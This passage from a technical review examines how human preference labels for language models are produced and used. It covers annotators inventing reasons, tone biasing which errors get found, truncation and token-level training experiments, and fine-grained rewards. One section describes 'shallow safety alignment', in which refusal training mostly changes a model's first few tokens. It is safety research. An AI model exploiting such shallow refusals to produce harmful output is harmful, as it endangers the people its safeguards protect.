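More recent evidence suggests that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and the researchers swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, people identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't objected to, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened more during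 swaps they didn't report than during ordinary trials, a sign of surprise or arousal.

Ten of the 41 never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. One was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but explained the choice anyway. These people knew what they had chosen and invented a reason because the task seemed to call for one.

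The two detection rates aren't directly comparable. Grassi and colleagues used more swaps, which gives people more chances to become suspicious, and showed each picture for five seconds before asking about it. They also counted a clear reference to the original choice as a detection. If Wu had done the same, detections would have risen from 18 to as many as 87 of the 200 trials, or 44%. Nine of Wu's annotators never objected but described the swap in a final questionnaire.

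Some people will give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, whether they don't notice the swap or merely go along with it. A developer who has only the written reason can't tell whether it is sincere.

### Justifying from memory and marking the text

Inventing reasons should be harder when highlighting than in Wu's task. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators marked spans before choosing a winner, with both responses in front of them, so they didn't have to remember anything and couldn't mark words that weren't there. The swap experiments are therefore weak evidence that highlighted faults are imaginary.

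A fault that an annotator highlights can be real without having affected the annotator's choice. None of the swap experiments measures how often this happens, because they change which response the annotator defends, not which sentence the annotator blames.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, developed a method that comes closer to answering this question. Participants choose between options that differ in several attributes, then report how they think they chose. The researchers fit mathematical models to the choices and compare the process that best fits each person's choices with the one that person reports. To apply this method to AI responses, researchers would need many pairs of responses that differ in known ways, such as a hedge in one and a wrong figure in the other. They could then check whether annotators who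 say they care most about wrong figures choose accordingly.

### How tone changes the errors people find

Marks can also be wrong about the text itself. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response changes which errors people find in it. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive, and to use simple or complex, technical language. They gave no such instructions in a baseline condition.

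Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained each of several kinds of error, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Because the hidden instructions might change how many errors the responses really contained, the three researchers carefully annotated a sample of 300 responses and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth. The table shows the percentage of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, and the percentage marked as misrepresenting information in the prompt. It leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

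| Style of response | Factual error, crowdworkers | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents prompt, crowdworkers | Misrepresents prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers found factual errors in about three times as many cautious responses as assertive ones, while the researchers found them in half as many cautious responses as assertive ones. The crowdworkers were therefore wrong about which type contained errors more often. Their count was 57% of the researchers' count for cautious responses but only 9% for assertive ones. Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

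Tone also seems to have affected how much repetition the crowdworkers noticed, even though spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. In the baseline condition, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%.

The researchers' figures are rough. A sample of 300 over five styles leaves at most about 60 responses per style, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to around 6 and 14 responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep the facts identical and change only the phrasing around them. Still, the crowdworkers missed so many more errors in assertive text that tone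 very likely influenced what they marked.

In the pens example, this would mean that the opening of response A affects how people judge its arithmetic. The hedge "I may be wrong, but" may make a reader look harder for a mistake and even mark the correct 91 as wrong, rather than the hedge itself. The plain opening of B would make its wrong 81 easier to miss.

Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that this happens with other qualities too. They paired some responses with a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked the misplaced response as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of the whole response, and that a bad impression makes them more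 likely to report specific errors.

### What an overall score leaves out

Before they varied the tone, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error affects an overall judgment. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the rating:

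$$\text{rating} \approx b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here $b$ is the predicted rating of a response with no marked errors, $e_k$ is 1 if crowdworkers marked error type $k$ and 0 if they didn't, and $w_k$ is the expected drop in the rating when that type is marked. The fitting method, Lasso, penalizes large weights and sets weights to zero if they contribute little.

Six of the ten error types affected the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, far more than factual errors or misrepresenting the prompt did. The four types with no weight, which included harmful content and bad grammar, were also the rarest, so the result is weak evidence of how much people mind them.

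Factual errors may have a low weight even if people care whether a response is true. The second experiment shows that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors, and an error that nobody notices can't lower a rating. A linear model also tends to give less weight to errors that are marked unreliably, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than about refusals (0.94). For training, the reason for the low weight hardly matters, because an overall preference carries little information about factual errors whether judges ignore them or fail to see them.

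### Faults that experts find only when asked

The crowdworkers who checked responses against a list of errors also gave an overall rating afterward. Their ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than did the ratings of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list primed people to weigh those errors more heavily. That is plausible, but the correlation could also be stronger because the same people supplied both the ratings and the error marks, and a person's rating should match their own marks better than a stranger's.

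*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of how a checklist changes what people find. Ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, they first read the answers and criticized them freely out loud, then went through them again with a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

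The judges were especially well qualified because they had written the source material. Without the checklist, all ten pointed out misinterpretations of their papers, and eight complained of wordiness. Six mentioned made-up information in general, but no more than three named any specific kind. Only one reported a citation that was fabricated in whole or in part, such as one with a wrong author or journal. The researchers counted eight who did so with the checklist, but their text identifies only five. The checklist added no new reports of misinterpretation or wordiness.

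The researchers suggest that experts neglected citations because they didn't know that models often invent them, and because checking references takes time. Part of the gain may have come from rereading the answers, since no comparison group reread them without the checklist. But rereading should have helped with every kind of error, and the largest gain was in citations, which the checklist specifically asked about. The AI system used Mixtral, a small open model from 2023, so current systems may make fewer such errors, though that doesn't change the finding about the experts.

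Checklists also have drawbacks. The experts found this one tiring, and it covered only errors the researchers had thought of. Three experts, reading freely, found an error that wasn't on the list: invented technical claims about the papers' content. A preference form with a checklist would therefore produce more marks for the listed faults, and annotators focused on the list might pay less attention to everything else.

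A fault that an expert finds only because of a checklist can't have influenced a preference the expert formed earlier. Suppose an annotator prefers one answer, then uses a checklist and finds a fabricated citation in the other. The citation is a real fault, but it doesn't explain why the annotator preferred the first answer.

### When there may be no preference to explain

All these experiments assume that the annotator had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and gave unrelated answers when asked again months later. The researchers distinguish these answers, called non-attitudes, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations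 come to mind.

Their evidence includes 44 cases in which the same annotator rated an identical exchange with an AI model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One annotator rated a bare greeting and the model's friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. They classified the second case as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

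These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. In the wider set of near-identical exchanges these cases came from, the same annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more in only 20% of pairs. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. Finally, these are all ratings of single responses, and an annotator who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose reliably between two responses side by side.

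Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They also argue that careless annotators don't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. Annotators probably have no real preference in at least some close comparisons. If they must still give a reason or highlight a span, they will have to produce one, and the marked words will look just like a fault that decided the outcome.

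Wu tested how bad labels affect a reward model by reversing some of them at random before training. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses fell by half when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. An annotator who picks at random is right half the time, so about a third of the labels would have to be random to do the same damage to the small model, and about two-thirds to the larger one. As Wu reversed more labels, the small model's scores also depended more on response length. Labels chosen without a preference may therefore both weaken the signal and leave the reward model relying on superficial features that no judge objected to.

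### Marks that are useful without being the cause

Someone studying why judges choose as they do needs the true reason, but a developer who wants better responses may not. Suppose the skimming judge in the pens example picks response B because of A's hedge, and the form then asks for any mistakes in B. The judge rereads B, finds the 81 and marks it. That mistake had nothing to do with the choice and is in the response the judge preferred, but it's the most useful information the judge could give the developer.

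A fault label can be useful even if it doesn't explain a preference. In mathematics, labelers mark the step where a solution goes wrong without choosing between two solutions. The fabricated citations that experts found with a checklist are also worth correcting, even if they wouldn't have changed anyone's preference. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that even a preference an annotator constructs on the spot carries some information about which considerations matter to that person.

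This defense requires the mark to be accurate about the text, even if it doesn't reflect the judge's actual reason. The Lucifer justification doesn't meet that requirement. The annotator's general wish for specific, accurate information is reasonable and might help a developer, but highlighting the words the annotator praised would reward a false statement.

The tone experiment raises a more serious problem, because the bias there was systematic. If developers trained a model on the crowdworkers' marks, they would penalize cautious responses for factual errors more often than assertive ones, even though the assertive ones probably contained more errors. Collecting more marks would only reproduce the bias. Developers could instead extract each factual claim, rewrite it in neutral language and have someone check it without seeing the original response. The response's tone could then no longer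 influence the verdict, though the verdict would not explain why a judge preferred one response.

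## Which part of the text predicts the preference

Researchers can also look for the fault by analyzing the choices in large preference datasets, without asking judges anything. If the beginnings of two responses predict the winner about as well as the complete texts do, the difference that mattered may be near the beginning. Qi and colleagues tested this by deleting the ends of responses before training. Models trained on the first halves did about as well as models trained on complete responses. Beginnings therefore contain a lot of information about which response won, but judges may not have objected to anything in them.

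### Training on the first half

The researchers kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in both responses of each pair and left the label unchanged. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from Gemma 2B, a small open model, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model got right.

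| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Halving the responses never lowered the score by as much as one point. Keeping only a quarter lowered it by 3 points with SHP, 6 with Skywork and more than 10 with the other two. The researchers give one figure per condition and no margin of error, so a difference as small as that between 75.9% and 76.4% means little.

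The totals hide some large changes in opposite directions. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety and reasoning. Cutting the Skywork responses to 40% lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% but raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. With half of each RLHFlow response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, and no other category improved by as much as half a point. With UltraFeedback, accuracy on reasoning fell instead, to 56.5% when a quarter of each response was kept.

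The large gains on reasoning are odd, because truncation removes wrong final steps like the 81 in the pens example. Truncation probably weakened some misleading cue that the reward models had learned from full responses, rather than making the models better at spotting mistakes. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest that truncation removes noise.

Harder comparisons seem to depend more on later text, at least with SHP. Accuracy on the harder chat pairs fell from 60.4% with full comments to 51.6% with only the first third of each, barely better than guessing.

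On UltraFeedback, the researchers also checked predictions against the dataset's labels, which is a more direct test of whether the beginnings of responses predict which one is preferred. Average accuracy over four criteria, including helpfulness and truthfulness, was 88% with either the full responses or the first half of each, 80% with the first fifth, and 71% with the first tenth. The first tenth therefore gave about half of the improvement over guessing that the full responses gave.

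They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork data, and GPT-4o judged the model's responses against a standard set. After adjusting for length, the model won 21.5% of comparisons before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% after training on first halves, and 21.1% after training on first quarters. The first half was therefore enough for the whole gain, but the gain was only about three points, and with 805 test prompts, chance can easily shift a result by one or two.

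### Who made the labels

Most of the Skywork labels didn't come from people, although Qi and colleagues call them human-annotated. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a reward model called ArmoRM picked the winner in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) in the dataset's original release. GPT-4 labeled another 10%, and people supplied the remaining 17%. About half of the human labels come from helpfulness scores that annotators gave to each response separately. The rest come from a safety dataset, where a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless. Neither set consists of side-by-side choices. Qi and colleagues used a later release, so the proportions in their data may differ slightly.

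Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback. The full RLHFlow collection has around 700,000 pairs, and Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels. The version used in the truncation experiment appears from its name to be a selection of 80,000 pairs, which could have a different mix of label sources.

These experiments therefore mostly show that the beginning of a response predicts an AI model's verdict on it. Human annotators often skip endings, but an AI judge processes the entire response, so skipping can't be the whole explanation for why beginnings predict the winner.

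The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) bears most directly on human judges, because people wrote the responses and other people voted on them. The responses are Reddit comments answering questions. According to Stanford's description, earlier comments collect more votes because more people see them, so SHP counts a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one.

Voters didn't have to compare the two comments, though, and may have read only one. Reddit also displays the scores, and a high score attracts more votes. The preferred comment isn't necessarily more accurate, since most comments cite no sources.

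The SHP row in the table also relies on RewardBench, so it shows how well a model trained on Reddit votes judges other response pairs. Qi and colleagues compared the beginnings of comments with the votes themselves by taking a model already trained with DPO and scoring each truncated comment by how much more likely that training had made it. They report that these scores still agreed well with the votes, and conclude that early signals are not just a product of how language models write, since people wrote these comments.

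### Length as a clue

When researchers cut both responses by the same proportion, the longer one stays longer. If judges tend to prefer longer responses, a reward model can learn this preference from any of the truncated versions without using their content.

This problem may be especially serious for SHP. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes the RLHFlow collection, reports that in a selection of 93,301 SHP pairs, the preferred comments averaged 174 tokens and the rejected ones 89. With a quarter of each, the averages would be about 43 and 22, so the preferred comment would still be about twice as long. This could partly explain why accuracy with SHP hardly fell.

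The obvious remedy is to trim the longer response to the same number of tokens as the shorter one. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that averages over a response's tokens instead of summing over them. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the resulting models' responses over a standard set of responses, after adjusting for length.

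| Text used in training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| First half of each response | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Both trimmed to the shorter one's length | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| Both trimmed to half the shorter one's length | 24.9% | 26.1% |
| Random tokens, to remove the effect of length | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| All tokens, with weights that fade with position | 15.1% | 12.5% |

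Making the lengths equal helped much more than shortening the responses. The model also did well with only the first half of the equal-length text, so beginnings are useful for training even when length doesn't predict the preference.

But with DPO, random tokens from anywhere in the response gained 9.5 points, compared with 11.8 for trimming, so most of the benefit came from removing the length difference rather than keeping the beginning. With SimPO, whose averaging already reduces the effect of length, random tokens gave no benefit while trimming gained 4 points, which is some evidence that beginnings matter more. The method with fading weights emphasizes the beginning most, giving tokens beyond position 200 less than 2% of full weight, and it did much worse than trimming with both DPO and SimPO.

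### Early signs of later faults

A response that is good at the beginning is usually good at the end too, so the opening can predict the winner even if the judge cared only about the ending.

Suppose each pair contains one response by a strong writer and one by a weak writer, and the judge looks only for an error in the last sentence. Strong writers make that error 10% of the time and weak writers 40% of the time. If both last sentences are right or both are wrong, the judge flips a coin, so the strong writer wins 65% of the time. A reward model that recognizes strong writers from their first sentence would also predict the verdict correctly 65% of the time, although nothing in that sentence affected the verdict.

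This objection is strongest where different authors wrote the two responses, as in SHP. In the Skywork pairs labeled by ArmoRM, one model wrote both responses, so the author's general ability can't explain the difference. But the opening could still commit a response to a good or bad approach.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much an opening commits a response. They define the quality of the first $k$ tokens as the average score of the complete responses that could follow:

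$$Q(y_{\le k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\, y_{\le k} \oplus y_{>k})\right]$$

Here $y_{\le k}$ is the opening, $y_{>k}$ is a continuation that a language model writes, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $r$ is the score of the result. The researchers took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut the winning and losing responses at various points, had a model finish each opening several times, and scored the results with ArmoRM. The winner's advantage appeared very early and grew by smaller and smaller amounts as they kept more of the original text.

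A better opening tends to lead to a better response, but this doesn't mean the opening contained the fault. If a response starts with a bad plan and the judge objects to the conclusion it leads to, $Q$ will fall at the plan.

Truncation can also remove the reason for a preference. In the pens example, the careful judge prefers response A because its answer is 91. The first half of A is roughly "I may be wrong, but 12 × 8", and the first half of B is "12 × 8 = 96,". Without the 91, a model trained on these halves would learn to prefer the hedge. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for tasks like mathematics, where the final answer can decide the preference. It lowered the result by 2.8 points on a dataset where trimming changed the outcome of 6.2% of comparisons, but improved it by 2 to 3 points on two datasets where trimming changed fewer than 2%.

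### Where trained models change most

Qi and colleagues also measured which tokens a trained model would choose differently. They compared a model after DPO with its reference, the same model before DPO, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence at each position:

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

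The sum covers every token $v$ that could come next. $D_t$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If only two tokens were possible, and the reference model gave them 50% each while the trained model gave them 80% and 20%, the divergence would be 0.19. Across 1,000 prompts, the divergence was high for the first tokens and fell steeply after that.

The researchers take this as further evidence that the preference signal is concentrated early, but the divergence should fall anyway because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Once a response to the pens question has reached "96 − 5 =", any competent model will give 91 nearly all the probability, before or after training. At the first token, a hedge, a greeting and the calculation are all still possible. Even if judges cared only about the final number, training could change the opening much more than the later tokens.

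In a second experiment, the trained model wrote the first tokens of a response and the reference model wrote the rest. For the same total divergence, these responses earned higher scores from a reward model than responses generated by blending the two models' probabilities throughout. A few early changes can therefore produce much of the improvement, though part of it presumably comes from the reference model continuing a good opening well.

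### Safety training and the first few tokens

A separate group, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), had already found the same pattern in safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after this training. On answers to 330 harmful requests, the two versions of each model differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

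Refusals are highly uniform: the trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untrained model could already continue a refusal if given its opening words. Supplying those words reduced its share of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words used. Training can therefore produce a complete refusal by changing little more than the opening of the response.

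Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training extends the change beyond the first few words of a response. People who write example refusals don't begin by complying and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so there is rarely a harmful continuation to penalize. By this argument, training would mainly change the first few words wherever a judge saw the fault, even if the worst part of a harmful answer was in its fifth paragraph.

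Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why a model learns less from later tokens. Even before training, a model given the first words of a refusal predicts roughly the right continuation. Training has little effect on tokens the model already predicts with near certainty, just as the push of $2(1-p)$ on a token in DPO shrinks as its probability $p$ approaches 1. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw output scores. When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this bound is about $0.14\,C$.

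The theorem assumes near certainty, but the measured probabilities were much lower. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant response, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the limit is $C$, which rules out almost nothing. The push on a token is 1 at a probability of 0.5, compared with 1.8 at 0.1. The measurements therefore suggest that the model learns less from later tokens on average, but still learns something from them. Lyu and colleagues describe the evidence as support for a softer version of their assumption.

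The same mechanism probably operates in ordinary preference training, since Xiao and colleagues found that models are also most uncertain near the start of ordinary responses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens regardless of the training method.

Training doesn't always change the opening of a response most. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The model diverged from its untrained version throughout the assessment, and most near the decision. The largest change may therefore come where a model commits to one kind of response, which in most chatbots is in the first few words.

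### Separating the explanations

None of the truncation experiments trained a reward model on only the last half of each response. If last halves predict the winner as well as first halves, the signal is spread throughout the text rather than concentrated at the start. A fair test would need people's side-by-side comparisons of responses of nearly equal length. Researchers could then train one model on the first 50 tokens of each response, a second on 50 from the middle and a third on the last 50, and test each on people's choices in new pairs.

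Even if the first 50 tokens best predicted the preference, that might only be because they are the best guide to the quality of the rest. An experiment that puts the same fault in either the first or the last sentence, and keeps the rest of the response the same, would settle this. It could also show whether judges skip a fault or give it less weight.

The divergence needs a different control. Researchers could train a second model on the same pairs, but choose the winner of each pair by coin flip. If this model also changes most in its first tokens, that pattern comes from how models learn and is not evidence of what judges prefer.

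### Predicting preferences from content

Another way to analyze labels is to look for what the winning responses have in common, anywhere in the text. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding such features without choosing them in advance. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, with about four active in any one pair.

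The features start out as numbers without names. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the choice:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

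Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Including $\ell$ keeps $\beta_j$ from including the effect of length merely because longer responses have more of feature $j$.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found and the percentage-point change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature.

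| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, public votes on chatbots | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, an early dataset of human judgments | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM, often on contentious topics | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
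| Reddit, a later version of SHP | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment, responses with varied values | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting helped in most datasets, but many preferences depended on the setting. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters liked unqualified answers, while PRISM annotators preferred neutral ones on topics such as abortion and religion. HH-RLHF annotators disliked responses with a feature that combines uncertainty with failing to answer, which doesn't show that they disliked hedged answers, such as one that begins "I may be wrong, but".

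The features predicted choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over guessing was 67% as large as a trained reward model's, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. In 5,000 comparisons with written explanations, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% mentioned at least one from a random set of inactive features. So annotators' written reasons contain some information about their choices, even though people sometimes invent reasons.

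Movva and colleagues caution that a feature can predict choices without causing them. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Annotators were probably objecting to responses that went off topic, but a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of the environment.

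Models learn from these features, whatever their cause. In many LMArena pairs, the voter preferred a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. A reward model trained on this data got 8.9% of a set of safety questions right, where guessing would get 25%. After researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

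The effects of features that tend to occur together are harder to separate. When clinicians compared medical responses in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), length, clarity and completeness predicted their choices about as well as accuracy and harmlessness did. The scores were 0.588 and 0.551, respectively, on a scale where 0 means no better than a model without these features. Leaving out a warning makes a medical answer both incomplete and less safe, though the study classes completeness as a surface feature, along with length and clarity. Clinicians also rated clarity and completeness themselves, so a good overall impression could have raised those ratings along with the others.

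Movva and colleagues' method doesn't record where in a response a feature appears, but several of the strongest features, such as refusing or answering directly, usually show up in the first sentence, and formatting is often visible early too. This may partly explain why half a response predicts the winner so well. Researchers could check by running the method separately on the first and second halves of responses and comparing which features predict the choice. The method would probably miss the wrong 81 in the pens example, because embeddings are unlikely to reveal whether an answer is correct.

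## Training models on feedback that says where the fault is

Text that predicts a preference may contain nothing the judge objected to, so it doesn't reliably show where to apply a penalty. Developers can target the fault itself by asking people to mark or correct it, or by using an algorithm to divide a whole response's score among its parts. Models trained in either way usually outperform models trained on undivided scores. But people who locate faults tend to supply other useful information too, so the clearest evidence that location matters comes from the algorithms, which don't need anyone to say where the fault was.

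### How much of the penalty reaches the fault

Suppose a 100-token response has five sentences of 20 tokens each, the fault is five tokens in one sentence, and training distributes a total penalty of 1.

| Where the penalty goes | Penalty per token | Total on the fault | Total on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The sentence with the fault | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
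| The faulty span | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

Marking the span puts 20 times as much penalty on the fault as spreading the penalty evenly over the response. Some of this difference comes from dividing the penalty among tokens. DPO and the group methods instead copy it to every token, so each faulty token gets the full penalty of 1 whatever the size of the unit. With these methods, a smaller unit only reduces the number of other tokens penalized, from 95 to 15 to none.

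A precisely targeted penalty also does more harm when it lands on the wrong tokens. If someone marks the wrong five tokens, the fault gets no penalty and five tokens with nothing wrong get 20 times the penalty they would have received if it were spread evenly. Random mistakes should largely average out over many responses, but a shared bias won't. The crowdworkers who overlooked most errors in assertive text would have left those errors unpenalized however many responses they marked. Penalizing the whole sentence is a compromise, since annotators who mark different words often have the same sentence in mind.

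### Three kinds of error and three sizes of unit

In an early experiment from June 2023, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large to answer ambiguous questions from Wikipedia passages. The model has under a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers, and the researchers widened each mark to a unit of text on which annotators mostly agreed.

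| Kind of error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 15,438 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 5,011 |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 6,821 pairs |

Each kind of error had its own reward model. The models for relevance and facts give a unit +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one, while the model for missing information gives the whole response a single score. The reward for token $t$ is

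$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ is the kind of error, $L_k$ the number of units for that kind, $T_j^k$ the last token of unit $j$, $R_k$ the reward model's score for the unit, and $w_k$ its weight. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each unit gets its score at its last token. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. The researchers set the weight for factual errors to 0.5, so a false sentence gets −0.5 at its final token.

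The value estimate then carries this penalty backward past the beginning of the sentence. With the researchers' $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a flat value estimate, the first token of a 20-token sentence gets 38% of the penalty, and the last token of the previous sentence gets 36%. Text after the false sentence gets none. The penalty therefore marks the end of the false sentence precisely but its beginning only roughly, unless the value estimate has learned to predict the error.

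Marking errors took about four times as long per answer as giving preferences. Both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, but annotators marked errors in only one answer per question and compared four (six pairs) when giving preferences. Wu and colleagues conclude from the per-question figures that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences.

On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer false facts and less irrelevant text in answers from a model trained on detailed feedback than in answers from one trained on preferences. They judged the detailed-feedback model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases (61 questions) and the preference model's in 24.5% (49 questions), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

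The automatic scores show a similar pattern. The share of sentences with no detected factual error was 0.749 before reinforcement learning, 0.781 after training on preferences and 0.816 after training on detailed feedback. Preference training lowered the relevance score from 0.513 to 0.482, while detailed feedback left it at 0.513. These scores come from the same reward models used to train the detailed-feedback model, so they are biased toward it.

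These gains are hard to credit to location, because the model trained on preferences had a single reward model, trained on 14,981 pairs, that picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time. The reward model for missing information was right 70.9% of the time. Completeness improved clearly even though missing information has no location in the answer, so some of the benefit must come from asking annotators a more definite question. Annotators also rewrote each answer to fix its errors, and the researchers used the rewrites to make the completeness pairs. A fairer test would add up the three reward models' scores and give the total at the last token, which would keep all the information except the location.

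The same researchers came closer to such a test in a second experiment, on toxic language. GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued prompts taken from the web, and an automatic toxicity detector scored the text from 0 to 1. In the whole-response version, the model got 1 minus the toxicity at the end. In the sentence version, it got the change that each sentence made:

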